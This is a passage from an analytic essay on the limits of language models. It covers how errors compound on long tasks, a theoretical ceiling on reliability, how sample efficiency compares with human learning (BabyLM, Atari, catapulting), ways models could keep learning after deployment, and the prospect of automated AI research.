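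Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that how errors accumulate depends on the kind of text. The accumulated error stays below a limit if each part of an output depends mainly on the parts near it. If distant parts depend on one another, keeping the error below a limit requires a verifier that periodically checks and repairs the text. Majumdar puts code in the first group and free-form writing in the second. This is debatable for large programs, where a change to one file often breaks another, but programmers have tests that act as the verifier.

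METR's measurements can be used to check the formula against real work. METR gives models software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 this length was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

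Such growth is compatible with compounding errors if the error rate keeps falling. The more telling figure is how a single model's success declines as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. A task of 4 hours and 49 minutes is 10.7 times as long, so at a constant error rate its success should have been

0.8^10.7 ≈ 9%

METR's estimate was 50 percent. The model therefore did far better on long tasks than the formula predicts from its performance on short ones.

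Error correction is one explanation, since an agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. Differences between tasks are another. If a model could always do half the tasks at every length and never do the other half, its success rate would not fall as tasks got longer, even if it never corrected a mistake. Either way, a single error rate per step describes these models badly. But mistakes show up quickly in most of these tasks. A consultant who misunderstands what a client wants may not find out for months, and LeCun's formula could be more accurate for work like that.

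The same figures also show that the length of task a system can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. It is half an hour if the work must be reliable, and five hours if the work can fail half the time. The system is much less useful to an employer than the five-hour figure might suggest, because somebody has to find out which half failed.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the least that users can count on from a model, whereas tests of difficult mathematics or long programming tasks show the most it can do. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

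The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they solved every family of question variants at least some of the time. But when a family counted only if the model answered all its variants correctly and consistently across repeated tries, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best result was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 percent. The weakest model had an 80-point gap between what it could do and what it did consistently.

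Compounding again explains some of this drop. Someone with an independent 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly will get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries.

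The best models could solve every family of problems, so their failures came from something that varied between attempts, not from a lack of ability. More reasoning helped with text and symbols, but much less with pictures, where most of the remaining errors were. If a model misreads a picture, further reasoning starts from the misreading, and checking doesn't help if the model looks at the picture the same way each time. The earlier calculation about checking doesn't apply in that case, because it requires a check that can detect the mistake.

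### What no model could know

Majumdar argues that better training can't remove every error, because some tasks have a ceiling on reliability. The ceiling is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where X is the prompt, Y is the desired output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the prompt, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Suppose a company has eight equally likely replies to customers, which is three bits of uncertainty. If the customer's message narrows them down to two, it has removed two bits, and R* is 2/3. No model can do better than this, whatever its size or design, because processing a message can't add information that isn't in it.

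The model may be able to look up the missing bit, such as whether the customer has a business account. Majumdar calls this a resolvable gap, which search, tools or a longer prompt can close. If the right reply depends on the reader's taste, there may be no fact to look up, and then the gap is permanent. By this classification, the ceiling is 100 percent for proofs and arithmetic, could rise to 100 percent for medical diagnosis with enough tests, and always stays below 100 percent for creative writing.

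The theorem is correct, but it isn't specific to transformers or text prediction and applies equally to people. A clerk with the same message would also have to guess between two replies. The ceiling therefore doesn't count against the sufficiency claim, which only requires models to match people. It does explain why giving a model the right files can improve its work more than making the model larger.

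As evidence, Majumdar shows that the leading models have similar scores on most writing tests, well below the maximum, while the mathematics tests on which they have similar scores are nearly solved. This fits the theory, but the scores may also be similar because developers train their models in similar ways. A judge who never gives full marks would produce the same pattern. To find a limit specific to language models, researchers would need tasks that people do reliably and models don't, given exactly the same information. The picture questions in Humanity's First Exam are a reasonable candidate, though a model with better vision might answer them reliably.

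## Learning from few examples and after deployment

A new employee looks things up in the files for a few weeks and then mostly remembers them, but a language model has to read the files again every time. People also seem to need much less experience than models to learn something, which Sutskever takes as a sign that a principle is missing. Others think the usual comparisons are unfair to models.

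### Counting the words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words by the age of 18.

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. He says that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which makes the gap "close to a million fold". Samuel Knoche published a rival essay, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, shortly before Patel's, and lists how much text went into some open models:

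| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 |

A million-fold gap would require 200 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range but five times the largest figure here. The count for people is also uncertain. Knoche cites recordings suggesting that small children hear only a few million words a year from adults, which would make the gap two or three times larger.

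Patel's stronger point is that models still learn inefficiently after pretraining. Companies such as Mercor and Surge hire specialists to write examples and scoring guides for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, far more teachers than an educated person needs to learn another programming language. During reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

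### What the ratio leaves out

**Sight and touch.** Children learn what most words mean by seeing and handling things. Knoche estimates how much information a child's eyes have sent to the brain by the age of 12, using about a million nerve fibers per eye, 10 bits per second per fiber, and a factor of 1.2 because the two eyes see nearly the same thing:

1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200 million waking seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

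Forty trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure the child has received 15 times more data than the model.

Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, so most of this data can't be essential. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, made the same point to Knoche about people who are both deaf and blind, and added that leading models also train on images. This is a good answer to the argument from the bit count, but people who can't see or hear still touch things, move around and find out what their actions do, and a text collection contains none of that experience.

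Evolution may have done a kind of pretraining for us, but it can't have stored anything like a trained network in our genes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and learning goals for the brain.

A small inheritance could still greatly reduce how much a learner has to learn. Knoche describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on patterns generated by randomly chosen grid rules before showing it any language. Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on text, mathematics or code up to 1.6 times faster. Although the patterns contained no facts about the world, training on them first helped more than training first on ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text.

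**Breadth.** A model's training text covers law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, which is more than any one person knows. But even if the 40 trillion tokens were split among a thousand separate subjects, each would still get 40 billion, or 200 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. This allowance is probably too generous, because real subjects overlap. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site raised a related objection, that people would do much worse than models if tested on predicting the next token.

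**Learning from the input.** A trained model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, accepts Patel's million-fold gap but thinks it is "measuring the wrong loop". If pretraining produces a fast learner, the amount of data it needs is little evidence of how fast that learner is. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that learning to drive, working out a puzzle's rule and settling into a new job may all require different kinds of sample efficiency. Models have become very good at the puzzles, but we can't infer much from that about how well they would learn a new job.

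### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much language a network can learn from as many words as a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Entrants may go through the text up to ten times, with no limit on computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

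The usual test of grammar uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next token and to fill in missing ones. It got about 81 percent of the pairs right when trained on 10 million words and 86 percent when trained on 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answer about 89 percent of the time.

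This is close to human performance with less than a hundred-thousandth of the text used for a leading model. It is good evidence that the transformer itself doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of a language's grammar. But the same model scored only about 58 percent on a test of basic facts about objects and people, where guessing would have given 50.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, argue that these models are less like children than they seem. A child hears each sentence once, but a model trained on 100 million words ten times over processes a billion. Only about 10 percent of GPT-BERT's training text was speech addressed to children, and the rest included educational web pages and synthetic text. Training on more realistic speech had mixed effects, and ordering the text by difficulty didn't reliably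 help. They conclude that models trained on realistic data generally remain below human level in grammar and probably learn it differently.

### Games learned in two hours

Video games make it easier to give a person and a program the same amount of practice. One standard test allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, learns to predict how a game will respond, plans with those predictions and keeps relearning from its past play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human score, its median score across the games was 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 of them. But in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

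People start a new game with knowledge that such a program lacks. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game, then disguised its ladders, enemies and other objects. People finished the original in less than two minutes, but when the main visual clues were hidden they took more than 20 and explored almost at random. Much of their speed in the original came from already knowing what objects such as ladders do.

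Byrnes objects that programs like EfficientZero replay and imagine far more games than they actually play, and that this practice should count too. Whether to count it depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company whose robot breaks something with every mistake cares only about real attempts, but someone asking whether the program learns like a brain should count all the practice.

A language model has already learned what ladders are for, and such knowledge should help it explore new games. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that it does, though those games are played on small grids. In November 2026, Patel still listed quick mastery of new video games as a key human advantage. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, by 2027.

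The gap between people and machines is largest in physical skills. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't taught robots to do complex, open-ended jobs. Self-driving cars need much more practice than teenagers do, but Knoche attributes part of this difference to the car's computer, which can hold only a small network. Small networks need more data to reach the same performance. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while the brain has about 150 trillion connections.

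Byrnes answers that nobody can yet train a general learning program on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and games and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Knoche estimates a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which would still be far more than a teenager needs.

### Larger networks, trained differently

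If larger networks need less data, a brain-sized one might close the gap. Patel argues from the Chinchilla formula that it wouldn't. When developers divide computation between size and text in the best way, the penalty for limited size is b/a times the penalty for limited text. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with less text, by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

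This is 8.5 with DeepMind's values for a and b, and 7.0 with Epoch AI's refit. Patel says about 10, but the exact number hardly matters when the gap is 100,000 or more. But the formula describes models trained in the usual way, and a different training method might follow another curve.

Gwern Branwen has proposed such a method in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024, revised June 2026). The proposal is speculative, and Branwen rates its chance of being right as "unlikely". It starts from an effect called grokking. Small networks that learn arithmetic sometimes memorize their training examples first and fail on new ones. Much later, although they no longer make errors on the training examples, they start to get new ones right because they have found the general rule.

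Branwen suspects that current models settle for memorized facts and shortcuts because these are the nearest way to a low loss, and that people generalize better partly because they memorize so little. The proposed recipe has these parts:

- a very deep network with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly 100 trillion, all active for every token
- a small, extremely varied collection of text, about the size of BabyLM's
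- a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, so that training keeps throwing the network out of solutions based on memorization and then lets it settle into better ones

Such a network would do badly for most of its training and remember few facts, but Branwen expects it would eventually handle hard and unusual problems much more reliably.

The Chinchilla formula implies that Branwen's idea should fail. It predicts a loss of about 3.9 for even an infinitely large network trained on 130 million tokens, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. Epoch AI's refit of the formula gives the same answer. The idea can therefore work only if the formula doesn't hold for this kind of training, or if a network can understand a great deal while predicting text poorly, as people perhaps do.

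A full test would take less computation than one might expect. One pass over 130 million tokens with 100 trillion weights takes about 8 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of what GPT-3 took. But the weights alone would fill 200 terabytes, and the method would probably need many passes. Branwen suggests starting with small networks and the hardest 0.1 percent of arithmetic problems, to see whether errors on those problems fall faster than under ordinary training. Kim and colleagues' work on limited text also favored large networks and strong measures against memorization. Their results are mildly encouraging, but they cut the data needed by a factor of five, not 100,000.

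### Why frozen weights matter

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel illustrates the drawback of fixed weights with an analogy. A student tries the saxophone for the first time, writes notes on the session and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes and tries. However many students add to the notes, none will play well on the first attempt, because the skill has to build up in one person's brain.

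The analogy works best for skills that people can't put into words. An experienced employee has a feel for which customers are about to leave or which drafts a manager will reject, but may be unable to explain it. The analogy is weaker elsewhere, because a model trained on internet text is less of a beginner than these students, and many workplace lessons, such as which supplier invoices twice, can be stated in a sentence.

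Companies also have practical reasons to freeze weights. A chip works efficiently when it loads weights once and uses them for many conversations at the same time, more than 2,400 in Patel's estimate for DeepSeek-V3. If every user had a fully separate model, serving each one could be more than 100 times less efficient. A model that changes daily would also be hard to test for safety, because the tested version would soon be out of date.

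### Four ways to keep learning

| Method | Where the lesson is stored | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The model's input | Keeps the original record | Fills up and costs more as it grows |
| Notes and retrieval | Text outside the model | People can read and correct it | Leaves out what nobody wrote down |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Can build lasting skills | Can damage older knowledge |
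| Updates during use | Weights or memory inside the network | Learns while reading | Little evidence that lessons last |

**Long context** needs no extra training. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel describes writing an essay with a language model. Its suggestions became good only after he had rewritten several paragraphs himself, and it lost its sense of his style when the session ended. A longer context window delays this loss. If a job produces 20,000 tokens a day, a million-token window fills up in 50 working days. Models became much better at finding details in such long inputs during 2026, but finding a correction is easier than acting on hundreds at once.

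**Notes and retrieval** let a model save lessons in files and look them up later. One of the strongest results of 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2's score on ARC-AGI-3 using only its own notes. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on the same games when the software also kept its earlier reasoning, which shows that notes can leave out useful information. Mowshowitz thinks Patel could solve most of his writing problem with better tools and a good description of his style, which is plausible for preferences Patel can describe.

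**Fine-tuning** changes the weights themselves. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves a large matrix W fixed and learns a small correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction takes only 131,072 numbers to store, less than 1 percent as many. A company could store a separate correction for each client.

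Further training can make a model lose skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model trained further on only insurance claims may get worse at translation because nothing in the new data penalizes bad translations. Mixing in old examples helps, and so does training the model on its own answers. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues combined training on the model's own answers with in-context learning. They showed a model a worked example, which improved its answers, and then trained the same model to answer that way without the example. The model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones.

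This fits Branwen's view that forgetting is a much smaller problem for large pretrained networks than researchers used to think. But learning a few skills in a laboratory is very different from learning from years of daily corrections, some of which will be wrong or contradict each other.

**Updates during use** let a model learn from text as it reads. In late 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues built a model that keeps training some of its weights to predict the text it is reading. A version with 3 billion weights gained as much from longer inputs as a model with ordinary attention, and ran 2.7 times faster on inputs of 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at recalling exact details because it compressed the text instead of storing it.

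Kimi K3 uses a related idea at the largest scale so far. Each correction that Kimi Delta Attention makes to its memory amounts to a small training step. But this memory lasts for only one conversation, so the model doesn't carry what it learns into later ones.

None of these methods yet does everything an employee's memory does, and opinions differ on how long it will take to build one that does. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by Transformer, reports that Patel and Sutskever saw continual learning as a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful.

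### The proof and the video editor

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". By June 2025, he had probably already spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast, according to a Dwarkesh Podcast essay.

The two jobs need different kinds of learning. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. It could try many approaches, a program could check every step, and the system didn't need to retain anything it learned afterward. A program can't check a video edit that way, because the standard is what Patel and his audience like.

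Suppose Patel corrects five cuts a week, or 260 in a year. A good editor might learn from one correction that guests shouldn't repeat themselves, and from another that a repetition can stay if it is funny. If reinforcement learning needed 500 scored attempts at each of the 260 cuts, Patel would have to watch 130,000 clips. He could train a reward model to score them instead, but it would have to learn his taste from the same 260 corrections.

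The example doesn't prove that continual learning is what's missing, because models also still misread pictures, and an hour of video takes up most of a long context window. An editor that can't see when a guest looks uncomfortable will make bad cuts however well it remembers feedback. Models can also already do part of the job by using notes. In a sponsor's message in September, Patel said his team used a product called Grok Bot, which reads transcripts and a file of his preferences, suggests edits and picks out possible clips. This is weak evidence because it comes from an advertisement, and his human editors still had work to do.

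A fairer test would give the same preferences and past edits to the model and to a skilled editor new to Patel. If the editor did better on the first day, the model would lack something other than experience with Patel, such as good vision or taste. If they started level but only the editor had improved after six months, the gap would more likely be due to the editor's learning on the job.

### Training for every job in advance

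Patel takes seriously the reply that models may not need to learn on the job, because developers can teach them almost everything beforehand. It would not be worth training a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a company trains a model once and uses it in billions of conversations. Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, commented on Patel's essay that the field should build on its strengths instead of obsessing over a human ability that models lack.

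Whether training a model for a task is worth the money depends on how many people do the task. Suppose it costs $10 million to collect the data and train the model. If 10,000 people do the task for $50,000 a year each, their wages come to $500 million a year, and the training pays for itself in about a week. If only one team of five does the task, it would take 40 years to recover the cost. Knoche thinks people will keep an advantage in work like this, which requires adapting faster than anyone can train a model, unless models learn to do it from examples in their context.

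Many jobs combine the two. An accountant applies rules that millions of others use, but in a company with its own habits. Broad pretraining could therefore automate most of the accountant's tasks without replacing the accountant. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that if a system that learns like a person is close, it makes little sense for the companies to spend so much on teaching models to use web browsers and Excel. The spending could still pay off if the new system takes several years to arrive.

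### Leaving the problem to automated researchers

In November 2026 Patel moved toward the view that AI could find the missing learning method itself. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automated research will compress years of progress into one year. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are already good at, because developers can see whether a new training method works better without needing a beautiful theory of why.

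A reader of the June essay had called a similar plan circular because it relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning. The plan isn't circular if the discovery needs only skills the systems already have. Evolution produced efficient learners through a very wasteful search. Lambert's objection is harder to answer. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years and make experiments far easier to run, but that this won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models' weakest skills, such as judgment and checking their own work, keep limiting what the models can do.

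Research on learning from little data may also be easier to automate than research on learning on the job. Learning from little data is easy to measure. An automated researcher could train thousands of small networks on 100 million words each and keep the methods that lower the loss, although a method that works at that size might fail in a large model. Learning on the job is harder to measure, because it takes months of real work to tell whether a system has become a better colleague. Simulated workplaces would be faster, but someone would first have to work out what makes a good colleague and build that into the simulation.
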